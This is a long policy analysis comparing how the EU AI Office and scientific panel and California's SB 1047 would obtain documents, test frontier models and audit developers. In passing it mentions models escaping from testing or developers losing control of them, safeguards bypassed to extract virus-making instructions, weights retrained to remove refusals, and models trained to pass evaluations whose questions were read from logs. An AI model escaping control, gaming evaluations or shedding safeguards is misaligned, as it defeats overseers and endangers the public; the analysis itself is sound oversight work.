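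The main weakness of Article 91 is that the Office has to know what to ask for. The Commission's summary of its powers over these providers lists requests for information and access to models, but no searches of company premises. If a provider conceals a worrying test result, the Office can fine it for a misleading answer, but only after learning of the result some other way.

### What the Attorney General could have demanded

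SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General obtain the unredacted protocol and auditor's report on request. This would have been simpler than an Article 91 request because the Attorney General would not have had to state a reason or suspect a violation. But the bill set no deadline for providing the documents. If a developer had stalled, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order the developer to comply, but could have sought a civil penalty only if the violation caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety.

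These documents did not include test results. The developer would have had to keep detailed records of its tests for as long as the model was available and five years more, but would not have had to send them to anyone. The auditor would have had access to the records as needed, while the Attorney General would have received only the description of the testing in the compliance statement. The final text does not require developers to publish their safety test results, although *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, says they would have had to.

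The Attorney General could probably have obtained the records another way. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the Attorney General, subpoena documents when they investigate matters within their jurisdiction. Under its terms, SB 1047 would not have limited other laws or existing rights and remedies, so the Attorney General would have kept this power. Possible violations of the bill would have fallen within the Attorney General's jurisdiction because the Attorney General was its main enforcer. No court ever decided the point, and if a developer had refused to comply, the Attorney General would have had to seek a court order, which takes time.

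The subpoena makes the two enforcers' powers to demand documents look more alike than they do from the bill's text alone. They differ more in what they receive without asking. A signatory of the Code has to send the AI Office its evaluation results for every model with systemic risk that it puts on the market. The Attorney General would have had to notice a problem first and then work out which records to demand, without a technical adviser.

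The bill was also weaker against misleading statements. An earlier draft would have required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but the August 2024 amendments removed that requirement. The final text prohibited false or materially misleading statements about the protocol, but only where they also broke another state law.

### Documents and dates

In this table, "release" means placing a model on the EU market or, for California, making it available for commercial or public use. The dates for the European framework, model report and incident reports apply to signatories of the Code.

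| Document | Recipient | Date relative to release |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Act** | | |
| Notification | Commission | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it; usually before release |
| Safety and security framework, unredacted | AI Office | At least about one week before |
| Model report with test results | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days after it with an interim report |
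| Serious-incident report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No link to release; 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement |
| Answer to an Article 91 request | Commission | No link to release; the Commission sets the deadline |
| **SB 1047** | | |
| Protocol, redacted | Public and Attorney General | Before training, on a literal reading |
| Protocol, unredacted | Attorney General | On request |
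| Test results | None; the developer keeps them | Recorded before first use or release |
| Compliance statement | Attorney General | Up to 30 days after first use or release, then yearly |
| Audit report, redacted | Public and Attorney General | Yearly, with no link to release |
| Audit report, unredacted | Attorney General | On request |
| Safety-incident report | Attorney General | No link to release; within 72 hours |
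| Computing-cluster records | Attorney General | On request |

### How a model or a risk can escape notice

Both systems rely on a number that the developer calculates. If a developer decides that its model is below the threshold, it sends nothing, and the enforcer may not know to ask. SB 1047 left more room for this because a model also had to cost more than $100 million "as reasonably assessed by the developer". For a model just over the compute threshold, this means $1 per 10^18 operations. With cloud prices close to that, a developer could have defended an estimate of either $1.05 or $0.95, and the lower one would have exempted it from the protocol, the statement and the audit.

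The EU threshold has no cost condition, and the Commission can designate a model that a provider has failed to notify, but it first has to know about the model. In July 2025 the chairs of the Code's safety chapter warned that the Office's staff were too busy with urgent deadlines to follow developments at the frontier, and that doing so was "nobody's job". They recommended a separate unit for this work. California's cluster records would have helped with this problem, at least for developers that rent computing power, if the Attorney General's office had requested them.

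Redaction would have been a bigger problem in California. By default, the Attorney General would have received the public copy of the protocol, from which the developer could remove trade secrets, confidential information and anything whose release might endanger public safety. The details that matter most for judging a weapons risk are the easiest to justify removing. The Attorney General could have asked for the full text, but would first have had to suspect that the missing passages mattered.

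The AI Office gets the full text from the start, except that a provider may redact a model report where national security law requires it. Since the United States classifies some information about nuclear weapons, an American developer might have to withhold some of its results on nuclear risk.

California's public version had the advantage that outside experts could have read it. Thezvi considered transparency the main thing SB 1047 added to existing law, and expected the public to spot a poor safety plan and press the company or the Attorney General to act. In the EU, signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The European public may therefore see less than Californians would have, even though the EU regulator sees more.

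Reports can also arrive too late to be useful, even from a developer that meets every deadline. One example is the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI confirmed in July 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act, so the dispute may be about whether the notification or the blog post came first. The Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so a company that publishes a blog post on the second day and reports on the fifth has met the deadline.

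The Code's deadlines do not apply to developers that have not signed it. They still have to notify the Commission and report serious incidents without undue delay, but they have no fixed date for a framework or a model report. According to Christoph, the Commission's guidelines warn that these developers will receive more requests for information and have to answer in more detail. This gives Meta, the largest developer outside the Code, a reason to sign, but the Office also has to spend more staff time on the companies that send it the least. SB 1047 would have avoided this problem because its reporting duties applied to every developer of a covered model.

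Even when a company has signed the Code, the Office may not get the documents it needs. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, the Office sent requests to both signatories after judging the documents they had volunteered about security incidents insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered those incidents. The Office may have even less information about older models still in their transition period.

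## Expert bodies in Brussels and Sacramento

Outside experts can help an enforcer judge a developer's documents and may know of dangers the documents omit. In the EU, a panel of 60 independent experts can formally warn the AI Office about a particular model. In California, the nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved general rules, but the bill gave it no role in a case against a single developer.

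### Who sits on the scientific panel

The AI Act created the scientific panel to advise the AI Office and national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's detailed rules and allows up to 60 members on renewable two-year terms. The Commission took applications for all 60 places from June to September 2025 and appointed the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Office's enforcement powers took effect two months later.

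The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for applicants with a PhD or equivalent experience, and with expertise in at least one of eight areas. These include model evaluation, cyber offence, developers' own security and the measurement of training compute.

At least four-fifths of the panel's members must be nationals of an EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these countries should have at least one member if a suitable candidate applies, and none may have more than three. The European Commission's list has 49 members from these countries and 11 from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum. The 11 include two Americans, two Canadians, two Britons and one Chinese national. The panel is therefore more open to foreigners than the AI Office, which can employ only EU citizens, but the Commission could not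 have filled it with researchers from the United States and Britain. Several members, including Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, helped write the Code of Practice.

Members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one. The ban starts when they apply, so it does not exclude people who have recently left a developer. Applicants must declare jobs, advisory roles and research funding from the past five years, including funding for their institution. The Commission publishes the declarations of those it selects. The ban does not cover work for the Commission, and the list includes Alessandro Abate, the Commission's scientific adviser.

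The panel's members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair. The AI Office provides the panel's secretariat together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The panel can adopt rules of procedure, including rules on voting, only if the secretariat proposes them and agrees to the result. The Office therefore has a say in how the panel votes on the warnings that the Office receives.

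### How a qualified alert works

The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel issue an alert when it has reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class, for instance when a provider has failed to notify the Commission of it. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard, because the panel does not have to show that anyone has come to harm or that the provider has broken the law.

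Members can start drafting an alert at any time, on their own initiative. The draft must name a contact at the provider, describe the facts and explain the reasons for concern. It can use information members have gathered themselves. If at least three members want a hearing with outside parties, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one. But the Commission has to publish who took part and what they concluded, so a hearing is a poor way to look into a model that only a few insiders know about.

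The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so a member who drafts an alert on their own initiative is not paid for it.

The panel needs a simple majority of all its members to adopt the alert, which at full strength is 31 of 60, so abstaining or not replying has the same effect as voting no. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes if nobody objects before a deadline. The Commission's regulation does not make clear whether the panel could adopt an alert this way. If it could, not replying would help the alert pass, but a single objection might be enough to stop it.

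The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, and the AI Office has two weeks from the day the alert is complete to process it. The Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert then does not count as complete until the answer arrives. If the Office asks on day 13, it has two more weeks from the day it gets the answer. The regulation does not limit how often the Office can do this.

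The Office must then either act or close the alert. It can request information from the provider, evaluate the model, or seek measures as strong as taking the model off the market. *Recital 163*, part of the Act's preamble, describes alerts as warnings that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers, so the panel can force the Office to decide but not to investigate.

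Before acting, the Office must inform the AI Board, a body of representatives from the EU's member states, and a message should be enough. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, however, the Office must consult the Board before it evaluates a model. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and does not expect to meet again until early March, according to Uuk. Neither law requires a meeting for this, so in an urgent case the Office could presumably consult the members in writing.

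If the Office closes the alert, the regulation does not require it to give reasons or to tell the AI Board. This is odd, because the Office must do both when it refuses the panel's request for a developer's documents, which is a less serious matter. If the Office acts on the alert, the secretariat appoints three panel members to advise the Commission on the measures.

### Asking for a developer's documents

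The panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider. Only a rapporteur, the member who leads a particular task, can make this request, and at least a third of the members (20 of 60) must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request covers only what the task needs.

The AI Office again has two weeks to decide, counted from the day the request is complete. It weighs the panel's need against the provider's trade secrets and can refuse. Under the European Commission's text of Article 91, the Commission "may" send the provider a request but doesn't have to, even when the panel has made a good case. Only the rapporteur and the contributors, usually two, can read the documents, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first explain how they will keep the material confidential, and the Office can still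 deny access if it foresees a security risk.

This procedure is awkward for members drafting an alert on their own initiative. The Commission appoints rapporteurs in consultation with the chair, so the drafters would need the Commission's cooperation before they could ask for documents. Only three people will have read the documents when the panel votes, so at least 28 of the 31 members needed for a majority would have to rely on what those three are allowed to tell them.

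The regulation also gives the panel access only to documents that the Commission requests on its behalf, so the panel has no right to see the model reports that developers have already sent to the AI Office. The Office might let individual members see more by appointing them to evaluate a model.

### The panel's first six months

The Commission has to publish the panel's rules of procedure, but it does not appear to have done so yet. Its page about the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, does not include them. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which covers the meeting of 23 November, does not mention their adoption. Of the Act's two other advisory bodies, the Advisory Forum, which represents business and civil society, adopted its rules on 16 November, and the AI Board endorsed new ones two days later. Until the panel's rules are public,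 outsiders cannot know how it would vote on an alert or how long members would have to reply.

The Commission has not announced any qualified alert either, though the panel may have sent one. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless they contain confidential material, but the regulation does not clearly extend this duty to alerts.

The panel has had some influence, although no alert has been announced. On 9 October it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of their models. It also discussed whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. But the panel's own work has barely begun. At the November meeting, its first in person, members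 were still discussing the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

### Who would have sat on the Board of Frontier Models

SB 1047 reserved most of the board's nine seats for people with particular backgrounds. This table follows the California Legislature's final text.

| Seats | Background | Appointed by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open-source community | Governor |
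| 1 | AI industry | Governor |
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor |
| 1 | AI safety | Governor |
| 1 | Cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor |
| 2 | Academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 2 | No requirement | Senate Rules Committee |

If Governor Newsom had signed the bill, he would have appointed five of the board's nine members, subject to Senate confirmation. The bill set no voting rule for the board, but if a simple majority had been enough, those five could have approved or rejected a regulation without the other four.

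Members of the California board were to be free of outside influence and take no instructions. They could have served for at most eight years in a row, but "at the pleasure" of whoever appointed them, so the Governor could have removed any of the Governor's five appointees at any time without giving a reason. Members of the EU panel have somewhat better protection. The Commission can dismiss them for specific reasons, such as a loss of independence, a breach of confidentiality or an inability to contribute.

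California's conflict-of-interest rule was stricter than the EU's. Board members could not have had a financial interest in any entity the board regulated, whereas applicants to the EU panel have to declare their investments. This would have made the industry seat hard to fill. Anyone employed by a frontier developer has a financial interest in it, so the member would probably have come from a smaller company that had never trained a covered model. That person would have been more independent but would have known less about how frontier developers work.

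The Governor could also have appointed an executive officer to run the board, again with the Senate's consent, and could have dismissed that officer at will. The bill mentioned no other staff for the board and no pay for its members.

### What the board would have approved

The Government Operations Agency would have written the rules, and the board would have had to approve them before they took effect. The agency would have had to produce two sets of regulations and one set of guidance by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

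The agency's first regulations would have updated the compute thresholds for covered models and for fine-tuned versions of them. The agency would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as likely to cause critical harm, similar thresholds in federal law, and input from academics, industry, government and the open-source community. If it had missed the deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force.

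The second set of rules would have bound the third-party auditors and would have had to be consistent with federal guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. If the board had rejected the agency's draft, auditors would have had only the bill's general instruction to follow best practices.

The guidance would have covered preventing unreasonable risks and could have spelled out developers' duties in more detail. It would have been the board's best chance to shape how companies test and protect their models, but developers would only have had to "consider" it. A court might still have used it to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

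The bill gave the board no express power to test a model, demand documents about it or block its release. Developers would have reported to the Attorney General, and the bill provided no way for the board to see the confidential parts of those reports. Board members could have read the redacted protocols and audit reports, which would have been public.

The Frontier Model Division, by contrast, would have had staff to examine individual models. The August 2024 amendments deleted the division and added four members to the board.

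### One warning, two bodies

Suppose a contract biologist is testing an unreleased model for its developer. She finds that the model gives usable instructions for making a dangerous virus, and that she can get around its safeguards in an afternoon. The company plans to release the model in six weeks. She tells an expert she trusts, who sits on the EU panel in one version of the story and on the Californian board in the other.

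The panel member could start drafting an alert the same day, and the biologist's account might well give the panel enough reason to suspect a concrete risk. But 30 other members, most of whom are not biologists, would have to agree with him based on one source. He could try to get the developer's test results first, but he would need to be appointed rapporteur and get the support of 19 other members, and the AI Office could then take up to two weeks before the developer received a request. If he went ahead without the results and won the vote, the Office would have two weeks to decide what to do.

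The developer could also argue that the panel has no right to send an alert about this model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* shows. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises a similar doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

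A good reply is that providers often have to notify the Commission of a model that is still in training, so parts of the Act must apply before release. It would be strange if the Commission could know about a dangerous model but the panel could not warn about it. Still, the objection is serious enough that a cautious Office might spend some of its two weeks considering it.

In California, the board member could have done very little about this model. The biologist would have taken a risk by talking to her, because the bill protected disclosures to the Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner but did not mention the board. Her best advice would have been to go to the Attorney General, who could have sued. The Attorney General could then have asked the board member to explain the biologist's findings, but the bill set out no procedure for this and did not oblige her to help. The Frontier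 Model Division would have given the Attorney General technical staff for that purpose.

The board as a whole could have urged the agency to cover this kind of weak safeguard in its next guidance. That might have made later models safer, but it would probably have come too late for this one.

The difference is just as clear for a model below both laws' thresholds. In the EU, the panel could argue in an alert that the model is still capable enough for the systemic-risk class, and the Commission could designate that one model. In California, the agency could only have lowered the compute threshold for every developer, with the board's approval.

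### Whether the bar for an alert is too high

The Commission's regulation justifies the majority vote by citing an alert's possible consequences for the provider. The majority requirement also stops a few members with strong views from keeping the safety unit's 40 or so people busy with one two-week deadline after another. An alert that 31 independent experts support is much harder for the Office to close without a good explanation. The limits on confidential data make sense too, since a developer's test results can reveal how to get around a model's safeguards, and three people are less likely to leak them than 60.

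But it is hard to get 31 votes from people with other jobs. Most of the panel's members work in academia, and the Commission does not pay them to read a colleague's draft alert. If only 40 of them answered an urgent call to vote, more than three-quarters of those 40 would have to support the alert. Members who know nothing about virology might sensibly abstain on the biologist's warning, and each abstention would make it harder to pass.

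The threshold for an alert also seems high, since an alert only requires the Office to decide whether to act, and stronger steps have their own conditions. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, for example, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk once an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A third of the members can already ask for a developer's confidential documents, which is arguably more intrusive than asking the Office to look at a problem. The same one-third threshold would be reasonable for alerts, at least urgent ones.

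The high voting threshold for a formal alert matters less while the panel and the Office work well together. Any member can raise a concern at a meeting, and the October discussion led to questions for two developers without a public alert. But an informal warning has no deadline. The panel would most need a formal alert if the Office were too busy or too reluctant to respond, and it would then need 31 votes from members, most of whom had not seen the evidence.

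## Testing models and auditing developers

A developer's documents can be wrong, so an enforcer may check them by testing the model to see what it can do, or by auditing the developer to see whether it followed its own safety rules. The AI Office can test models itself. SB 1047 would have left testing to the developer and had a private auditor check the developer's compliance.

Model tests and developer audits each miss problems that the other can catch. Suppose a developer's safety plan requires two virologists to test a model for a week before release. An auditor can find out whether they came, how long they worked and whether managers acted on their findings. If the virologists overlooked a dangerous ability, though, the audit will find nothing wrong. A new test might reveal the ability, but not that the company keeps the model's weights on a poorly protected server.

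### When the AI Office may test a model

Under the European Commission's text of Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check its provider's compliance, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Those two words mean the Office does not have to wait for an alert. The article also does not require the Office to request information before it investigates systemic risk, so this route is faster in an emergency.

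In both cases the AI Board, which the Office must consult first, can advise against an evaluation but has no veto.

The Office can test a released model without Article 92 by using it as any customer can. A developer can also volunteer more, as Anthropic did when it offered ENISA access to Mythos. Article 92 matters when the model is unreleased or the Office needs more access than a customer has. For an unreleased model, the developer could again argue that the Act does not yet apply.

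### What access the Commission can demand

The European Commission compels access by adopting a decision addressed to the provider. Its implementing regulation of July 2026 requires the decision to specify the technical means, tools and components, as well as the conditions and deadline for access. The decision can also set minimum technical requirements, including how quickly the model must respond and how much work it must handle at once.

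Such requirements can determine whether a test is practical. Suppose an AI agent attempts each of 500 tasks ten times, and every attempt takes an hour. The test takes 500 hours, or about three weeks, if the provider's connection allows ten attempts at once, but only about a day if it allows 200.

The regulation lists several forms of access the Commission can request. The right-hand column of this table gives examples of how a tester could use each.

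| Access | Possible use |
|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | Send the model thousands of questions and tasks automatically |
| Source code | See how the software around the model filters questions and answers |
| Model weights | Retrain a copy so that it stops refusing, then measure what it can do without safeguards |
| Hosting infrastructure | Confirm which version of the model is answering |
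| System state during use | Inspect or change what is happening inside the system and see how its behaviour changes |

Access can also include everything available to the provider's own employees. The provider must remove technical or other obstacles that would seriously hamper the evaluation.

In a "black-box" evaluation, testers see only a model's inputs and outputs. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* that outside evaluators also need to study a model's internals to find hidden risks. For example, a model that refuses every question about viruses may be unable to answer them, or it may be able to answer them well but have good safeguards. Only a tester who can remove the safeguards can tell which is true, and the difference matters if someone later steals the model's weights.

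Deeper access also creates a security problem, which Tlaie and Farrell discuss in their paper. If a tester has a copy of the weights, a thief could steal them from the tester as well as from the developer. To address this, the regulation requires the Commission to assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing the expert.

The Commission can also tell the provider to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Without this power, a provider could read the test questions in its logs and train the model to pass the next round. But companies also use logs to detect intruders, so switching them off makes it harder to notice if an evaluator's account is being misused.

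The main limit is that access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. The Office could easily justify demanding a model's weights to investigate weapons risk, but less easily to check whether the provider's documentation is complete. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access, and a provider that considers a demand excessive can challenge it in court.

Campaigners for strict enforcement supported the draft regulation. Uuk (2026) recommended seven improvements in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* but welcomed the legal certainty the regulation would bring.

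### Who may test on the Commission's behalf

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It normally selects them through an open call, and it can keep a standing list of experts to appoint later without a new selection procedure. It can also hire evaluators through public procurement or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. In an urgent case, appointing experts from the panel or an existing list would be quickest.

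Experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, including those they are not evaluating. To judge this, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert.

A strict ban would have been easier to apply but could have excluded many of the best candidates. Until the AI Office's powers took effect, evaluators who wanted to study an unreleased model usually needed its developer's permission, and often a contract. Under the more flexible approach, the Commission may have to defend each choice.

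The Commission must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before, but the regulation does not specify whether earlier work for the Commission counts for or against independence.

Providers can object to an expert but cannot veto one. The Commission may end an appointment if an objecting provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria, if a change in the expert's circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. Experts must stay independent throughout the appointment, but the regulation sets no waiting period before they can take a job with the company they tested.

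The AI Office plans to hold a workshop on embedded evaluations. These would combine testing with auditing, because an evaluator who spends weeks inside a company can both test its models and see whether its staff follow the safety framework when a deadline approaches. If the Commission appointed such evaluators under Article 92, it could demand the staff-level access they would need under its existing powers.

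### Outside evaluators whom developers choose

In addition to official tests, the EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test their models, but it exempts a company that has searched and found nobody suitable. The European think tank interface had recommended a similar rule, with an exemption only after a four-week search.

Developers choose these evaluators, so the AI Office needs a way to judge them. In June 2026 the European Commission invited experts to discuss how qualified and independent the evaluators should be. It said the discussion did not cover the experts it appoints itself. The Office selected 20 organisations, and 19 took part in an online workshop on 15 July. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which the Commission published in October, describes the Office's plan to score evaluators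 on their qualifications and independence.

To do well, evaluators should know the risk they are testing for, have the skills to run a good evaluation, and be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants generally liked the proposal but raised concerns and suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The Office has said its views may change as the field develops.

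The scores could affect how much weight the Office gives to a developer's model report. If the Office publishes enough of the scoring system, developers could also work out in advance which evaluators it is likely to trust. interface wanted the AI Office to go further and run a formal accreditation scheme.

### SB 1047's yearly audit

The California Legislature's final text of SB 1047 would have required yearly audits, starting in January 2026, of all the developer's main duties, including cybersecurity, the ability to shut a model down, testing and safeguards. The developer's safety and security protocol had to be specific enough for a third party, such as an auditor, to tell readily whether the developer had followed it.

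The audit report had to contain:

- a detailed assessment of what the developer had done to comply
- any violations the auditor had identified, with recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had enough authority
- the lead auditor's signature certifying the results

SB 1047 would have let auditors see unredacted material as needed, but it neither required them to test the model nor expressly gave them access to it. An auditor could have found the developer's testing methods in its records, but would probably have needed the developer's cooperation to repeat the tests.

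The audit SB 1047 would have required covered, among other duties, the ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To certify full compliance honestly, an auditor would have had to judge how dangerous the model was. In practice, that judgment would have rested largely on the developer's own test results.

The audits would have begun in 2026, a year before the state's binding rules for them were due. During that year, auditors would have had only the instruction to follow "best practices for auditors", in a field that had few established practices, so two auditors could have applied quite different standards to similar companies.

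### Penalties for auditors

SB 1047's penalty clause for auditors appears to contain a drafting error. It would have penalised an auditor for violating paragraph 6 of the audit provisions, or for violating any other paragraph intentionally or with reckless disregard. But paragraph 6 requires the developer to publish the audit report and show it to the Attorney General, so an auditor could hardly violate it. The drafters probably meant paragraph 7, which forbids auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report.

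The mistake would rarely have protected a dishonest auditor. Someone who knowingly misrepresents an important fact has almost certainly acted intentionally, so the other half of the clause would have applied. A merely careless auditor would have faced no penalty under either half.

The size of the penalty is less clear. The clause sets a limit of $50,000 for a first violation, but mentions only violations of the section on computing clusters. The limit is $100,000 for later violations and $10 million in total for a group of related violations. A court might have applied the $50,000 limit to auditors as well, which would have been a small risk for a firm with a yearly contract from a company that spends more than $100 million on training a single model.

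The audit provisions contain a second wrong reference. They require auditors to follow the agency's regulations but cite the subdivision on compute thresholds instead of the one on auditing. The error would probably have done little harm, because the correct subdivision describes the auditing rules as binding. In the EU's implementing regulation, the rule on dismissing an expert after a provider's objection similarly cites a paragraph on confidentiality instead of the one on objections.

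### What later American laws did about audits

A 2025 amendment to SB 53 added an audit requirement much like SB 1047's. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the amended bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety plans. The results would have gone to the Attorney General. The Legislature later dropped this requirement, and also removed audits from bills on companion chatbots and on AI in health care.

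In July 2026 the committee noted that California had still not enacted a requirement for independent AI audits. It concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct audits, by what standards, and how to keep auditors independent and accountable. SB 1047 would have required audits to begin a year before those questions were settled.

Illinois was the first state to require such audits. Its SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, applies to large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). As the committee described the bill, the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explains any material deviation. The internal controls section of the auditor's report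 closely resembles the one in SB 1047.

Illinois requires the report to give more information about the audit itself: the auditor's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have. This lets a reader judge how thorough the audit was, which the report contents required by SB 1047 would not have guaranteed. No audit is due until 2028, so there is not yet any evidence from Illinois on whether this type of audit works.

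On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The first requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' summary, *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may offer audits of a company's internal controls for complying with state law. The agency can investigate auditors, remove them from the registry and refer them to the Attorney General.

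The second law creates "independent verification organisations", auditors whom the agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The enacted text requires the agency to develop criteria for them by 1 January 2028 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An earlier draft would have set up a seven-member commission to write safety standards, but the Legislature removed the commission on 24 August, according to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group that opposed the bill. The Legislature had also removed the Frontier Model Division from SB 1047 in August 2024.

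Neither law obliges a developer to undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813, which he wrote, as a voluntary framework. The table compares these laws with SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to undergo an audit | Yearly | Yearly | None |
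| Timetable | Audits from January 2026, binding rules by January 2027 | Audits from 2028 | Criteria by January 2028, registry by January 2029 |
| Conflicts of interest | Left to the agency's rules | Disclosure in the report | Limits on payment, jobs and other ties |
| Who sees the findings | Attorney General; public in redacted form | Attorney General and emergency agency; public in summary | The audited company |

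The new deadlines suggest that SB 1047's deadline for auditing rules was realistic. AB 1405 gives the Government Operations Agency nearly 28 months from signing to open the registry. If Newsom had signed SB 1047 in September 2024, the same agency would have had about 27 months to issue the rules. The Legislature could have solved the problem by starting the audits a year later.

### Whether enough qualified people exist

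Business groups have argued that hardly anyone is ready to carry out AI audits. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. In August 2026, the Business Software Alliance opposed SB 813, objecting that the bill would let the state recognise auditors without requiring minimum experience, accreditation or an independent check of their methods.

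These groups represent companies that might have to pay for audits, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. The industry is also divided. The Business Software Alliance lists OpenAI as a member, but Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both California laws.

But supporters of outside checks agree that the field is young. interface calls it nascent, and the Alliance for Secure AI, which backed SB 813, told the Legislature that no reliable standards existed for who was qualified to test advanced AI. Supporters and the business groups disagree about what should come first. The Business Software Alliance wants lawmakers to decide where AI needs outside checks before creating a system of recognised auditors. interface expects new organisations to enter the market once the law guarantees them customers. If it is right, there may never be enough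 auditors unless the law requires audits first.

The AI Office selected 20 organisations for its July workshop, which gives a rough idea of the size of the European pool of testers, though some may have qualified through their work on AI policy instead of their experience in testing.

The shortage is probably less severe for auditing than for testing. Accounting firms have long checked whether companies follow their own procedures, and much of an SB 1047 audit would have been familiar to them. AB 1405 conditionally exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements, which suggests that the Legislature expects them to take part. Far fewer people can judge whether a model was adequately tested for biological weapons risks. An accounting firm could hire a few specialists for this, but it would be competing for them with the AI Office and the developers.

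The EU needs more of these specialists for each evaluation, but it can choose how many evaluations to carry out. SB 1047 would have required every covered developer to be audited each year and, unlike the Code of Practice, made no exception for developers that could not find a good auditor. Some developers might therefore have met the requirement by hiring a weak one.

### Who pays the auditor

SB 1047 described the audit as independent but let the developer choose the auditor. The bill did not bar the auditor from selling the developer other services or limit how many years a developer could keep the same firm. The agency's regulations would have had to address these issues.

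The small number of customers would have made the conflict worse. Suppose four firms share the audits of ten developers, an average of two and a half clients each. A firm that loses one client over a harsh report loses 40% of its income from these audits, while the developer can choose from three other firms.

Companies in other industries pay their own financial auditors, so payment alone does not make an audit worthless. But a financial auditor who covers up a problem can lose a professional licence and face large claims from investors. SB 1047 would have given AI auditors less reason to resist pressure from the companies paying them. The Legislature had removed accreditation from the bill, so auditors would have had no state approval to lose, and the penalties were small.

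California's 2026 laws fill part of this gap. SB 813 lets a verification organisation charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but forbids any payment that depends on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking or negotiating a job with a company while they are auditing it, and from taking on an audit if other ties would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Earlier drafts also required a 12-month wait between working for a company and auditing it, in either order, but the official summary of the final law does not include this.

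According to the committee, Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework suggests that governments pay evaluators or arrange a shared fund, so that no evaluator depends on a single developer. It would also let evaluators publish their concerns about a developer, as long as they protect confidential information. A shared fund would remove the threat of losing a client, but someone would have to assign evaluators to developers. The Government Operations Agency could have done that under SB 1047 if the bill had given it the power and the money.

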